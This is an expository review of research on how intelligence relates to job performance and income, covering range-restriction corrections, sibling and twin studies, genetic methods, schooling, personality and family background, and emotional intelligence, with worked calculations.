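If employers pay for good work, the returns to intelligence depend partly on how much it improves that work. For years the standard estimate was Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor. That figure relies on a large correction for range restriction, since researchers can observe performance only among applicants who were hired.

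The correction uses the ratio U, the SD of test scores among applicants divided by the SD among the people hired. If r is the correlation among those hired, the correlation among applicants is

R = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Suppose a firm tests its applicants and hires the top half. The standard deviation of test scores among those hired is then 0.60 of the standard deviation among all applicants, so U, the ratio of the applicants' standard deviation to that of those hired, is 1.67. A correlation of 0.25 among those hired would mean a correlation of about 0.40 among all applicants.

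Sackett, Zhang and colleagues accepted this arithmetic in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) but objected to how researchers had used it. Many studies test employees whom the firm hired by another method, such as an interview. Intelligence test scores seldom correlate above 0.5 with the results of other hiring methods. Even at 0.5, if a firm hires the top half of applicants by interview, the SD of test scores among those hired is about 0.92 of the SD among all applicants. Correcting for this raises the correlation of 0.25 to 0.27, not 0.40.

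Studies of existing staff rarely report how widely the original applicants' scores varied. Researchers had therefore taken U from studies of applicants, where firms may have selected on the test itself, and applied it to every study. When Sackett and colleagues dropped this practice, the estimates for most hiring methods fell by 0.10 to 0.20, and structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, had the highest estimate.

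The revised correlation between intelligence test scores and job performance is 0.31. The correlation is lower still in more recent data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* pools 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average observed correlation is 0.16, or 0.22 after correcting for error in the performance ratings and, in studies of applicants, for range restriction.

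Defenders of the older estimate reply that the restriction is visible in the data. Most of the older evidence comes from the United States Employment Service's test battery, whose manual gives the SD of scores in each sample. These SDs are smaller than in the working population. The defenders argue that it does not matter whether hiring caused this, because the range also narrows as people move into jobs that suit them, poor performers leave and the best win promotion. They add that scores vary only about 10% less among applicants for a given job than in the whole population, so basing the correction on the population exaggerates it only slightly.

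In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues reply that they favour a correction whenever researchers have the information for it. They object that the original studies often lack a record of how the employees got their jobs.

The dispute is partly about which population to consider. An employer needs the correlation among its own applicants. Someone asking how much intelligence matters across a society has more reason to use the whole workforce, which favours a larger correction.

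But correcting for range restriction alone probably would not bring the estimate back to 0.51. Applying a U of 1.67 to the 0.22 from this century's studies gives only about 0.35. Sackett and colleagues suggest that the figure fell because manufacturing jobs have become rarer and work now depends more on dealing with people. Their critics suspect instead that the newer studies are unrepresentative. By 2000 most specialists considered the value of intelligence tests settled, so later studies may have come mainly from researchers promoting some other measure.

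The lower estimates also reduce the estimated value of a bright employee. Schmidt and Hunter's figures implied that one SD of intelligence adds about 28% to a manager's output. If the correlation for managers falls in the same proportion as the overall correlation, which fell from 0.51 to 0.31, the gain is about 17%. Not all of this gain reaches the manager's pay. Lang and Kell note that the few studies comparing job performance with career progress found that the two are not strongly related.

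## Whether intelligence itself causes the higher earnings

Parents who do well on intelligence tests tend to have children who do well on them. These parents also tend to have more money, live near better schools and know people who can offer a young person a job. A correlation between test scores and income may therefore include the effects of these family advantages. Strenze's index of parents' status could not fully separate those effects from the effect of intelligence, because it leaves out much that families pass on.

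People who score higher on intelligence tests may also have family advantages that raise their income, in which case a simple comparison of high and low scorers combines the two effects. For example, if people earn 20% more for each standard deviation of intelligence, and family advantages account for 8 percentage points of that, intelligence itself accounts for the other 12. Researchers can't assign intelligence at random to measure its effect directly, so they look for people who share a family, and sometimes all their genes, but have different scores.

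### Brothers and sisters

Siblings who grow up together share parents, an address and family income, so f is about the same for both, and subtracting one sibling's income from the other's removes it. In *Income Inequality and IQ*, Murray (1998) applied this method to the American youth survey that began in 1979, which often included several young people from one household. The sample had 2,859 pairs of full siblings who had lived with both parents until the younger was at least seven. In 1,074 of these pairs, one sibling had an IQ in the middle half of the population, roughly 90 to 109, and the other scored above or below that range.

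The siblings in the middle range had on average 13.5 years of education and worked 42.5 weeks in 1993, when the people in the survey were 28 to 36. Their median earnings that year were $22,000. The table gives the gap between them and their brothers and sisters.

| IQ of the other sibling | Average IQ gap | Years of education | Weeks worked in 1993 | Median earnings in 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
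| 120 or more | +21.8 | +1.9 | +2.4 | +$11,500 |
| 110–119 | +11.8 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +$4,000 |
| 80–89 | −11.2 | −0.8 | −3.7 | −$5,000 |
| Below 80 | −21.1 | −1.6 | −9.7 | −$9,750 |

When only one sibling in a pair had a college degree, that sibling had the higher IQ in 88% of cases. At the bottom of the range, much of the earnings gap came from time out of work. The difference in weeks worked almost disappeared among pairs where both siblings had been in the labour force all year.

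Across all the sibling pairs, each extra IQ point went with $453 more in yearly earnings. When Murray treated the same people as unrelated and controlled for background with an index of their parents' status, the figure was $446. The index therefore accounted for about as much of the family's influence on this estimate as comparing siblings did. A rich home may still raise the earnings of both siblings, but the sibling comparison is designed to ignore this effect.

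The economist Sanders Korenman and the sociologist Christopher Winship had earlier made a stricter comparison of siblings in the same survey. For the earnings of people who worked all year, the coefficient on intelligence was 5,548 when controlling for the index of parental status and 5,317 when comparing siblings. For years of schooling, it fell from 0.59 to 0.45. That is a fall of nearly a quarter, although Murray, who reprints these results, calls such differences fractional. The sibling estimate for earnings has a standard error of 852, so a similar proportional fall in earnings is also consistent with the data.

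Murray also looked at people who had grown up with both parents and outside the poorest quarter of families. The median earnings of the top tenth of scorers were 4.8 times those of the bottom tenth in the whole survey, but 3.5 times in this group, mainly because its lowest scorers earned more. The Wilson Quarterly's *The IQ Obstacle* describes a follow-up of 733 sibling pairs from stable and fairly affluent homes. The median family income was $52,700 for siblings of average intelligence and $60,500 for those Murray classed as bright.

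Edwards and DeYoung revisited the question in 2026, using about 2,000 families from the same survey. They divided each person's test scores into the average for the siblings in that family and the person's difference from that average. If intelligence alone mattered, a given difference in either part should predict the same difference in success. For occupational status, the coefficient on general ability was 0.53 between families and 0.40 within them. Education showed a similar drop. They could not get an estimate from their model for the later survey, of people born in the early 1980s, so these American sibling results all describe one generation.

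### How test error grows in a comparison of siblings

Part of every test score is luck, and subtracting one score from another removes much of the real variation while leaving the luck in place. Let each score have a variance of 1 and a reliability of ρ, and let the scores of siblings correlate at r. The difference between two siblings' scores has a variance of 2(1 − r). Because luck on the day is independent for the two, the real part of the difference has a variance of 2(ρ − r). The reliability of the difference is therefore

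(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If the test has a reliability of 0.90 and siblings' scores correlate at 0.45, the reliability of the difference between siblings' scores is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. Measurement error would then shrink the estimated effect by 18% between siblings, compared with 10% between strangers. Correcting Murray's $453 on these assumptions gives about $554. A smaller effect between siblings than between strangers may therefore be partly due to measurement error.

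Measurement error only partly explains why intelligence has a smaller effect on occupational status within families than between them. Edwards and DeYoung combined ten tests, which gave a reliability of 0.91 within families and 0.97 between them. If error were the only reason for the drop, the coefficient of 0.53 between families would have fallen to about 0.50 within them. After correction for error, the effect within families is about four-fifths of the effect between them. The other fifth probably reflects advantages that siblings share.

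Comparing siblings removes only the influence of what they have in common. One sibling may be healthier or more persistent than the other, or may have had more of their parents' attention, and any of these could raise both test scores and pay. Full siblings also share only about half of the genes that differ between people, so genes that affect both intelligence and other useful traits can still produce a link between intelligence and pay.

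Schooling raises scores as well. *The Effect of Education on Cognitive Ability*, by Falch and Sandgren Massih, used tests that the same people took at 10 and at 20. Among people with similar early ability, each extra year of school raised IQ at 20 by 2.9 to 3.5 points. Some members of the American survey were in their early twenties when they took the test, so the better educated sibling may have scored higher because of the extra schooling. But the effect is too small to explain Murray's largest gaps. Siblings with an IQ of 120 or more had 1.9 extra years of education, which would add six or seven points at most, but they led by almost 22 points.

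### Identical twins

Identical twins share nearly all their genes as well as a home, and usually a school and friends. Economists first studied them to find out how much a year of schooling raises pay. If twins are equally able and one studies for longer, the extra schooling should explain any difference in their pay. The argument fails if the twin who studies longer is also cleverer.

Sandewall, Cesarini and Johannesson (2014), in *The co-twin methodology and returns to schooling*, tested the assumption of equal ability on 890 pairs of Swedish men born between 1950 and 1975. The men had taken the enlistment test at about 18, and tax records gave their incomes for 2005. Writing Δ for the difference between two twins, the equation was

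Δ log income = β × Δ schooling + λ × Δ test score + error

A twin who scored one SD higher than his brother earned 7.4% more at the same level of schooling, though given the standard error the figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%. If twins had equal ability, any difference in their scores would be pure test error and λ would be zero. Including the test scores also lowered the estimated return to a year of schooling from 3.4% to 2.8%. The returns to schooling estimated in earlier twin studies therefore probably included some of the effect of ability.

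Extra schooling before the test is unlikely to explain the result. Sandewall and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the pairs in which both twins had completed three years of high school and so were still in school when they took the test. In these 453 pairs, the effect of one SD was 12.9%, with a larger margin of error.

Test error is a much greater problem for twins than for other siblings. The twins' scores correlated at 0.82, so if the test had a reliability of 0.90, the difference between twins' scores would have a reliability of only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. More than half of the variation in those differences would come from test error. Dividing the 7.4% estimate by 0.44 to correct for this error gives about 17%. That is slightly more than the 16% rise in income per SD found when the same men are treated as unrelated, without adjusting for family or schooling.

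The correction is very sensitive to the assumed reliability, however:

| Reliability of the test | Reliability of the difference between twins | Corrected effect of one SD on income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.72 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 0.17 | 44% |

The study is therefore good evidence that the link survives when genes and home are the same, but a poor guide to its size.

Whatever made one twin score higher than the other may also have affected his pay in other ways. A twin who was smaller at birth or had a serious illness might have a lower score and less energy for work. Sandewall and colleagues found some sign of this, since the twin who was heavier at birth tended to earn more. They conclude that comparing identical twins is a poor substitute for an experiment that assigns schooling at random. The same objection applies to using twins to study the effect of intelligence.

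The sample included only men who earned at least 70,000 kronor (about $11,000) in 2005, so the result misses any effect that intelligence has on whether a person works at all. Differences in schooling and test scores together also accounted for only about 2% of the variance in that single year's income differences between twins, who had the same genes and parents.

### Genes as a lottery within families

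Genes are fixed at conception, so neither school nor a good job can change them. This appeals to researchers who want to know which way an effect runs. In *Associations between common genetic variants and income*, Kweon, Burik and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest search so far for genetic differences associated with income. They combined data from 12 countries, with an effective sample of 668,288 people of European descent, and found such differences in 162 regions of the genome. Carrying one more copy of a typical variant from these regions was associated with only 0.3% higher income, or $169 a year for an American on median full-time earnings.

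A polygenic index combines many such associations into a single score for each person. The index for income accounted for 1% to 5% of the variance in income, depending on the country and the measure. In a British sample, people one SD higher on the index had 12.3% higher household incomes.

That figure may still include the family's influence. Parents with a high index pass on some of the relevant genes and may also provide a richer home. Researchers can separate the two because each child receives a random half of each parent's genes, so differences in the index among children whose parents have the same genes are due to chance. Kweon and colleagues reconstructed the parents' genes from those of close relatives and held the parents' indices constant. The effect of a person's own index then fell to 49% of its former size for household income and 51% for occupational income, which is based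 on typical pay in a person's occupation.

The paper's headline result, that only a quarter of the index's predictive power is a direct genetic effect, is the same finding in different units. Predictive power here means the share of variance explained, which depends on the square of the effect, and 0.49 × 0.49 is 0.24. The other three-quarters may come from the homes parents create, from people marrying others like themselves, which strengthens the associations, and from ancestry differences that the statistical controls missed.

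Even the direct half is an effect of genes linked to income, and those genes need not work through intelligence. They could influence health, risk-taking, persistence, or a trait such as height that employers favour. The genetic overlap between income and education is closer. The genetic correlation, which measures how far the same variants go with two traits, is 0.92 between income and education, but only 0.66 between education and performance on cognitive tests. Squaring 0.66 gives 44%, so more than half of the genetic variation in education is unrelated to what the tests measure. If a study finds that siblings with a higher index for education earn more, it shows that something heritable that helps at school also raises earnings. Intelligence is probably a large part of it, but the study does not show how large.

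Researchers use Mendelian randomization to try to isolate the effect of intelligence, using only genetic variants associated with test scores. Suppose people who carry a certain variant score 0.02 SD higher and earn 0.3% more. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimate of 15% higher earnings per SD of intelligence. In practice, researchers combine the results for dozens or hundreds of variants.

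The method depends on three assumptions. The variants must be associated with intelligence, which large samples can establish. They must have no connection with family background or ancestry. This is doubtful in samples of unrelated people, since about half of the income index's effect was not direct. Comparing siblings can largely solve the problem. Finally, the variants must influence income only through intelligence.

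The last assumption, that every variant used in Mendelian randomization affects income only through intelligence, is the hardest to defend. *Genome-wide analysis identifies molecular systems and 149 genetic loci associated with income* describes how genes can affect one trait through another, for example by shaping which foods people like and so their diet and health. If some of the variants used for intelligence also make people more patient, the estimated effect of intelligence will include the effect of patience, and comparing siblings doesn't prevent this. Statistical checks can detect variants whose effects are out of line with the rest, but they work less well when most of the variants have the same side effect.

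### The route through schooling

The Wisconsin Longitudinal Study has followed about 10,000 people who graduated from the state's high schools in 1957. The sociologist Robert Hauser concluded from its data that intelligence affects economic success almost entirely through schooling. Among people with the same education, those who had scored higher as teenagers did little better. The German study of careers up to about age 40 found much the same. But everyone in Hauser's sample had finished high school, so his results cannot show how intelligence affects the prospects of people who leave school early.

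The genetic data fit Hauser's conclusion. If the genes behind test scores affected income only through education, the genetic correlation between test scores and income should be about 0.61, the product of the correlations between test scores and education (0.66) and between education and income (0.92). It is actually 0.63. When Kweon and colleagues removed the genetic associations that income shares with education, the remainder had a correlation of only 0.03 with cognitive performance. Their income measure may exaggerate the role of education, though, because much of the sample had data only on occupational income, which ignores pay differences within the same job. The genetic correlation with education was 0.95 for occupational income but 0.81 for individual income.

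Intelligence can raise earnings by helping people get more schooling. If a bright child becomes a doctor, the high income depends on ability as well as on medical school, because ability got the child admitted and through the exams. Holding schooling constant leaves out that contribution and measures only how much more a bright person earns than a less bright one with the same education. Results like Hauser's therefore don't show that schooling matters and intelligence does not, though people sometimes cite them to argue this.

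Comparing people with the same schooling can make intelligence look less useful than it is. An average scorer who finishes college has often had something else in their favour, such as determination, and a very bright person who drops out may have had something against them. Murray raises this point about the siblings in the American survey. Those with IQs of 120 or more had jobs 10.9 points higher on a prestige scale than their brothers and sisters in the middle range. The gap was 7.6 points when both siblings had a college degree and 3.4 when neither had one. Schooling probably explains part of the reduction and selection the rest, but the two smaller gaps come from only 32 and 21 pairs respectively.

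How much of the effect comes through schooling also depends on how much schooling raises income. Among the Swedish twins, treated as unrelated men, one SD of intelligence went with about 1.4 more years of education and 16% more income. Each year of schooling appeared to raise income by 7.2%, so the extra education would account for about 10 of the 16 percentage points. But that 7.2% also includes the effects of ability and family. If a year adds only 2.8%, as in the comparison within twin pairs, schooling accounts for about 4 points. The lower figure may be too low, since errors in recorded schooling also matter more when one twin is compared with the other. Still, the range is wide enough that it looks too strong to say the effect comes "almost wholly" through schooling in Sweden.

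Years of schooling are a crude measure of education, since an engineer and a drama teacher may both have studied for 16 years. If intelligence helps people enter better-paid fields or more selective colleges, an equation that measures education only in years will include that benefit in its estimate of intelligence's direct effect.

Economists also disagree about why employers pay more for education. Some think people learn useful skills at school and that brighter students learn more of them. Others think a degree works mainly as a credential. Employers cannot see an applicant's ability or persistence, so they pay for a certificate that few people without these qualities would have obtained. In both cases, intelligence raises a person's income. But if degrees are only credentials, part of the gain comes from outranking other applicants and would disappear if everyone became brighter and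 studied longer.

Under the credential theory, the payoff to schooling need not collapse when test scores are held constant, because employers who never see the scores would pay for a degree even if it had taught the applicant nothing. The payoff fell by about 15% among the Swedish twins and by 18% in the American studies that Bowles and colleagues collected, so these results don't count against the theory.

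A better test is to follow workers as employers get to know them. If a degree stands in for ability that employers cannot yet see, its influence on pay should fade as workers gain experience, and the influence of test scores should grow. In 2001, the economists Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret found this pattern in the American youth survey, which suggests that credentials matter most early in a career. The same pattern could appear if schools taught skills that less educated workers later learn on the job, so it does not show that schools teach little. The low pay of GED holders counts against the simplest form of the theory, since they have a certificate too.

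How much schooling adds to income also varies between countries. Norway has the lowest financial return to a college degree in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Kweon and colleagues found that the genetic correlation between education and occupational income was only 0.69 there, compared with 0.95 in their data as a whole. If intelligence raises income mainly by helping people get degrees, it should raise income less where employers pay less for a degree.

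## Personality and family background compared with intelligence

Even if the correlation between intelligence and income is 0.3 to 0.4, as the higher estimates suggest, most of the differences in people's incomes have other causes. Researchers have most often compared intelligence with personality and family background, and they have reached opposite conclusions about which matters more, sometimes from the same survey.

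### The five-factor model and conscientiousness

Psychologists usually describe personality with the five-factor model, also called the Big Five. Its traits are openness to experience (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised, dependable and persistent), extraversion, agreeableness, and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism). Most large surveys measure these traits by asking people to describe themselves. A common questionnaire has only ten items, two for each trait, and people rate how well each item describes them on a seven-point scale.

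Conscientiousness is the personality trait most likely to rival intelligence as a predictor of success, at least at school. *What Grades and Achievement Tests Measure* (Borghans, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2016) cites a review by Arthur Poropat in which conscientiousness predicted academic performance almost as well as intelligence did. In the paper's own sample of 347 pupils aged 15 or 16 at a Dutch high school, scores on a short test of matrix puzzles correlated at 0.38 with a standardised achievement test but at only 0.11 with grades, which depended more on personality. One likely reason is that grades reward months of homework, while a test takes only an hour or two. The pupils all came from the upper two of the school's three tracks, and this narrower range of ability probably lowered both correlations.

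Conscientiousness predicts pay much less well than intelligence does. Zisman and Ganzach (2022), in *The claim that personality is more important than intelligence … has been greatly exaggerated*, analysed six surveys, five American and one German. The average correlation with (log) pay was 0.07 for conscientiousness and 0.28 for intelligence. The two traits were almost unrelated in these surveys, so nearly all of what conscientiousness predicts about pay is information that intelligence scores don't provide. In one of the surveys, of Americans in midlife, more agreeable people earned less, partly because women scored higher on agreeableness and earned less than men.

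### What Swedish psychologists saw in an interview

People may not describe themselves accurately, so a trained observer's judgement could be a better measure of personality. At the Swedish enlistment test, psychologists gave nearly every man an overall score for noncognitive ability after a 25-minute interview. This score covers much the same traits as the leadership score, which only men with a cognitive score of 5 or more received. One aim of the interview was to identify men who could not function in a group.

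In 2011 the economists Erik Lindqvist and Roine Vestman compared how well this score and the cognitive score predicted men's later careers. Men who were unemployed or had very low yearly earnings tended to lack noncognitive rather than cognitive ability. Intelligence better predicted skilled workers' wages and differences in earnings above the median. A plausible reason is that keeping any job requires turning up, coping with pressure and getting on with people, while complex and well-paid work also requires a lot of learning.

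Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues (2018), in *The rising return to non-cognitive skill*, used the same two scores to study men aged 38 to 42 between 1992 and 2013. They confirmed that noncognitive ability had more influence than intelligence on whether a man had a job. For the wages of men in work, the ranking depended on whether they held schooling constant:

| One SD higher in | Wages, all men | Wages, men with equal schooling |
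|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | +11.4% | +6.6% |
| Noncognitive ability | +9.8% | +7.9% |

Each figure holds the other ability constant. The figure for intelligence falls more after controlling for schooling because intelligence has a correlation of about 0.5 with schooling, compared with 0.3 for noncognitive ability. The right-hand column, which controls for schooling, is more useful to an employer choosing between two graduates. To estimate how much a child's abilities will benefit them later, the left-hand column is better because it includes the benefits of getting further in school.

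The comparison also depends on how accurately each ability is measured. Edin and colleagues use reliabilities of 0.73 for the cognitive score and 0.50 for the interview score, so half the variance in the interview score is error. The cognitive figure may be too low, since identical twins' scores on that test correlate at 0.82. Still, if the interview score is much noisier than the cognitive score, an uncorrected comparison understates the return to noncognitive ability more than the return to intelligence.

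In the private sector, the wage premium associated with one standard deviation of noncognitive ability rose from about 7% in 1992 to 14% in 2013, while the return to intelligence has fallen since 2000. The return to noncognitive ability rose most in the top tenth of the wage scale. The advantage Lindqvist and Vestman found for intelligence among better-paid men may therefore not last.

### The dispute over which predicts more

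Borghans, Heckman and colleagues concluded that personality generally predicts important life outcomes better than IQ does. Part of their evidence came from a study that has followed people born in Britain during one week of April 1970. A matrix test at age 10 accounted for only about 1% of the variance in log wages at 38. Personality measures from the same age together accounted for more. They included self-esteem, the belief that one controls one's own life, and teachers' ratings of antisocial behaviour. Personality also predicted years of schooling, arrests, body weight and life satisfaction at least as well as the matrix test did.

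In a 2007 review, Brent Roberts and colleagues similarly found that personality traits predicted early death, divorce and occupational attainment about as well as intelligence and parents' status did.

Zisman and Ganzach tested the claim for education and pay using six surveys of about 25,600 people in total. The table gives the average share of variance that intelligence and the Big Five each accounted for on their own.

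| Outcome | Intelligence | All five personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Education completed | 23.2% | 5.3% |
| High school grades | 22.9% | 2.4% |
| Pay | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Intelligence has a large lead in predicting education and grades. Its lead in predicting pay is smaller than the shares of variance suggest, because those shares are squared correlations. The correlations themselves are 0.28 and 0.20.

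Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an intelligence test. For the two American youth surveys, Zisman and Ganzach used the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), which covers arithmetic, mathematics, vocabulary and reading. Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries (2022), in their *Comment* on the reanalysis, object that this is an achievement test. They argue that motivated and conscientious pupils learn more and take tests more seriously, so AFQT scores partly reflect personality, and using them to measure intelligence attributes some of personality's effects to intelligence. They call their own ranking of personality above IQ a "side-result", although it appears in the abstract of the original paper.

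Zisman and Ganzach had already tried using conventional IQ tests, whose scores were in the school records of about 12% of people in the 1979 survey. With these tests, intelligence accounted for 7.5% of the variance in pay, down from 14.8% with the AFQT but still more than three times the 2.2% for personality. The school tests may not be purer measures of intelligence than the AFQT, however. Salkever (2015) argues that the tests behind the "IQ" data in an earlier paper by Heckman's group do not qualify as intelligence tests either, by the group's own definition.

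The averages depend heavily on the choice of test. Without the two youth surveys that used the AFQT, intelligence would account for an average of 5.9% of the variance in pay and personality for 4.9%. Of the four remaining surveys, one measured only vocabulary and another measured literacy and numeracy, so even this comparison is not based purely on reasoning tests.

The personality measures also have problems. People in the 1979 survey filled in the ten-item questionnaire at an average age of 53, more than 30 years after they had earned the school grades it was supposed to predict. Zisman and Ganzach corrected for the low reliability of such questionnaires, but not for changes in people over three decades. After their correction, intelligence explained an average of about 8.7% of the variance in pay, and personality about 5.7%. The two explained almost equal shares in two surveys, and personality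 explained clearly more in the Wisconsin study.

The difference in pay between men and women explains much of the Wisconsin result. Men there scored higher on openness and earned more, which made openness appear to raise pay. Zisman and Ganzach then compared intelligence and personality, holding sex, age, family background and the other predictor constant, and intelligence predicted pay better in all six surveys. It added an average of nearly 5 percentage points to the explained variance in pay, while personality added less than 2. Zisman and Ganzach did not hold schooling constant, a step that made noncognitive ability the stronger predictor in Sweden.

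Both teams analysed the survey of Americans in midlife with the same measures and found that personality accounted for about 5% of the variance in pay. But intelligence accounted for 1.8% in one analysis and 9.1% in the other, and this discrepancy is unexplained. Zisman and Ganzach included 41 high earners whom Borghans and colleagues had left out, but removing them made little difference. Golsteyn and colleagues did not address the discrepancy in their reply.

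The two teams also studied different outcomes. Zisman and Ganzach left out health and life satisfaction because people rate these themselves, just as they rate their own personalities, and a gloomy person may rate both low. This precaution is reasonable, but it excludes the outcomes for which the evidence for personality is strongest. In the 1979 survey, Borghans and colleagues themselves found that IQ predicted wages and physical health better than personality did, while personality better predicted mental health and voting.

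Neither side's results justify a general ranking. Intelligence is clearly the better predictor of education in the six surveys, and probably has a modest lead for pay before controlling for schooling. Zisman and Ganzach concede that self-ratings may be a poor way to measure the traits that lead to success. The Swedish results support this, because an interviewer's score predicted wages almost as well as the intelligence test did. Stankov (2023), in *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, also attributes part of the dispute to the choice of measures and finds little support for using the Big Five to predict life outcomes.

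### Parents' status and The Bell Curve

In *The Bell Curve*, Herrnstein and Murray used the 1979 youth survey to compare how much a low test score and a poor home each hurt a person's prospects. They entered the AFQT score and an index of the parents' education, income and occupation in the same equation. Low scorers were more likely to be poor, unemployed or on welfare, to drop out of school and to commit crimes. These relationships generally held after adjusting for the index, as a review in Reason (1995) noted. Herrnstein and Murray concluded that intelligence mattered more than parents' status.

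In *Inequality by Design*, Fischer and five other Berkeley sociologists (1996) reanalysed the same data with a fuller measure of background, adding factors such as number of siblings, whether both parents lived at home, and the kind of school and community a person grew up in. Together, these factors affected the risk of poverty at least as much as test scores did. The sociologists also argued, as Heckman's group later would, that the AFQT largely measures what people have learned at school. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, summarises their conclusion in *Researchers Refute the Bell Curve* as a refutation of the claim that inherited intelligence causes inequality.

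Korenman and Winship (1995), in *A Reanalysis of The Bell Curve*, compared siblings and largely upheld the book's estimates of the effect of intelligence. But they found that errors in the book's index of parents' status had caused a serious underestimate of the effect of that status, and that the index left out important features of a family, such as having only one parent at home. They judged family background to be at least as important as intelligence, and possibly more important.

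A worked example shows how the index could distort the estimate for family background more than the estimate for intelligence. Suppose that intelligence and background correlate at 0.4 and that one SD of either directly raises income by 0.30 SD. If the test is perfect but the background index has a reliability of only 0.6, an equation containing both will give intelligence an effect of 0.35 and background an effect of 0.22. Intelligence then looks 1.6 times as important as background, mainly because the estimate for background is too low.

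Murray's main reply to such criticism was to compare siblings. The comparison supports his estimate of the effect of intelligence, but it cannot show whether intelligence or family background matters more, because it removes the family's influence without measuring it.

A fuller measure of background also has a weakness, because an equation that attributes all of its effects to the home may count some of the influence of inherited ability as an influence of the environment. Parents' intelligence may affect how many children they have, whether they divorce and where they live, and children inherit some of the genes behind their parents' scores.

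Herrnstein and Murray also reported that children's test scores depended little on the family's status once the mother's AFQT score was held constant. *The intergenerational transmission of "intelligence"* found this result to be very fragile. Any one of three changes overturned it: using a more representative sample that included Black and Latino children, allowing for curved relationships, or using a richer measure of status.

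The criticism therefore casts less doubt on the estimated effect of intelligence than on the claim that intelligence matters more than family background. This is consistent with Strenze's pooled studies, in which parents' status predicted income about as well as intelligence did.

### Occupations

In newer studies, intelligence's advantage over family background as a predictor is clearer for occupational status than for pay. The German study *Occupational Success Across the Lifespan* included both predictors in one equation and found that childhood intelligence had an effect of about 0.4 SD on occupational status at each of three career stages, compared with about 0.25 SD for family background. One SD of intelligence corresponded to 8 points on the status scale when people started work, roughly the difference between a legal clerk and a detective inspector.

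The effects on income were smaller. At the start of a career, childhood intelligence one standard deviation higher was associated with 13% more income, or about €200 a month, roughly twice the effect of family background. At 40, only family background had a statistically significant effect. The change over time was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

Research that Edwards and DeYoung cite found that differences between occupations account for a little over 20% of the variation in IQ, which means that a person's score correlates at about 0.45 with the average score in their occupation. The rest of the variation is among people who do the same kind of work. Noncognitive ability also sorts people into jobs. Edin and colleagues found that Swedish men whose strengths were mainly noncognitive increasingly moved into social, abstract and non-routine occupations, and that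 differences between occupations accounted for about half of the rise in the return to noncognitive ability.

### How much remains unexplained

Zisman and Ganzach's full equations for pay include sex, family background, the five personality traits and intelligence, plus age in the surveys that covered a wide age range. Together these account for 8% to 27% of the variance in log pay, averaging about 19%. The highest figure, from Wisconsin, is mostly due to the gap between men's and women's pay.

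The Swedish data give a higher figure. Year and age alone account for 18% of the variance in men's log wages between 1992 and 2013. Adding the two ability scores raises this to 41%, and adding schooling raises it to 44%. The abilities therefore explain about 28% of the variance left after accounting for year and age, or about 32% with schooling included. About two-thirds of that variance remains unexplained, even though the records cover only employed men within a five-year age range and convert part-time pay to its full-time equivalent, which removes much of the variation found in other surveys.

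Eliminating the pay differences associated with test scores would leave most inequality in place. Brookings subtracted the amount associated with AFQT scores from each person's earnings in the 1979 survey and found that overall inequality would hardly change. If intelligence accounts for 8% of the variance in log pay, removing its contribution reduces the standard deviation by only about 4%.

The unexplained variation in pay reflects luck, but also errors in recorded wages, health, choice of career, where people live, and traits that no survey measured well. Borghans and colleagues cite an estimate that wage errors make up at most 25% of all the variation. At that maximum, the average of 19% explained in the six surveys would be about 25% of the real variation in pay.

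Researchers sometimes attribute to luck what they did not measure. Fortune (2023) reported on a study of 59,387 Swedish-born men. The researchers thought family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme occupational success. They had the men's cognitive scores and 11 years of earnings but no measure of noncognitive ability, so some of what they attributed to luck or family could be due to motivation or social skill.

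## What emotional intelligence and political skill add

Most surveys of pay leave out social skill, which psychologists have tried to measure as emotional intelligence and as political skill. Emotional intelligence is, roughly, skill at recognising, understanding and managing one's own and other people's feelings. Political skill is skill at understanding colleagues and using that understanding to influence them. Enthusiasts have made large claims for emotional intelligence. Daniel Goleman, whose 1995 bestseller made the term famous, held that it predicts job performance better than general intelligence does. *Emotional Intelligence and Transformational and Transactional Leadership* (Harms and Credé, 2010) quotes another writer who credited it with close to 90% of what separates outstanding leaders from average ones.

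### Three measures with one name

Some researchers measure emotional intelligence with a test that has right and wrong answers. In the best-known one, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, people name the emotions that pictures convey and say how they would handle feelings in imagined situations. Scorers compare the answers with those of experts or of most other people, and the second method could penalise someone who notices what most people miss. *Emotional Intelligence* (Joseph and Newman, 2015) describes evidence that this test measures a specific ability within general intelligence, alongside others such as verbal and quantitative reasoning.

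Other researchers have people rate their own emotional abilities on a questionnaire. A third group uses broad inventories, often called "mixed" measures, which combine such ratings with personality, motivation and self-confidence. Joseph and Newman call the result a "grab bag of everything that is not cognitive ability". One popular inventory includes the items "I like my friends" and "I fight with people", according to *Does leadership still not need emotional intelligence?* (Dasborough, Ashkanasy and colleagues, 2021), an exchange of letters between three defenders of the idea and three critics.

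Women score about half a standard deviation higher than men on the scored tests, but rate themselves almost the same as men do on both kinds of questionnaire. This suggests that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of emotional ability.

### How much a second trait can add

A new measure may correlate well with success and still tell an employer nothing new, because it repeats what an intelligence test has already shown. Incremental validity is how much a second measure improves a prediction once the first is already in use. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the two measures with the outcome, and r₁₂ their correlation with each other. Together they account for a share of the variance equal to

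R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose intelligence has a correlation of 0.30 with an outcome, emotional intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 with it, and the two traits correlate at 0.30. Intelligence alone accounts for 9.0% of the variance in the outcome, and both together account for about 11.8%. Emotional intelligence would account for 6.3% on its own, but it adds only about 2.8 percentage points to what intelligence explains. It would add the full 6.3 points if the two traits were unrelated, and nothing if they correlated at 0.83.

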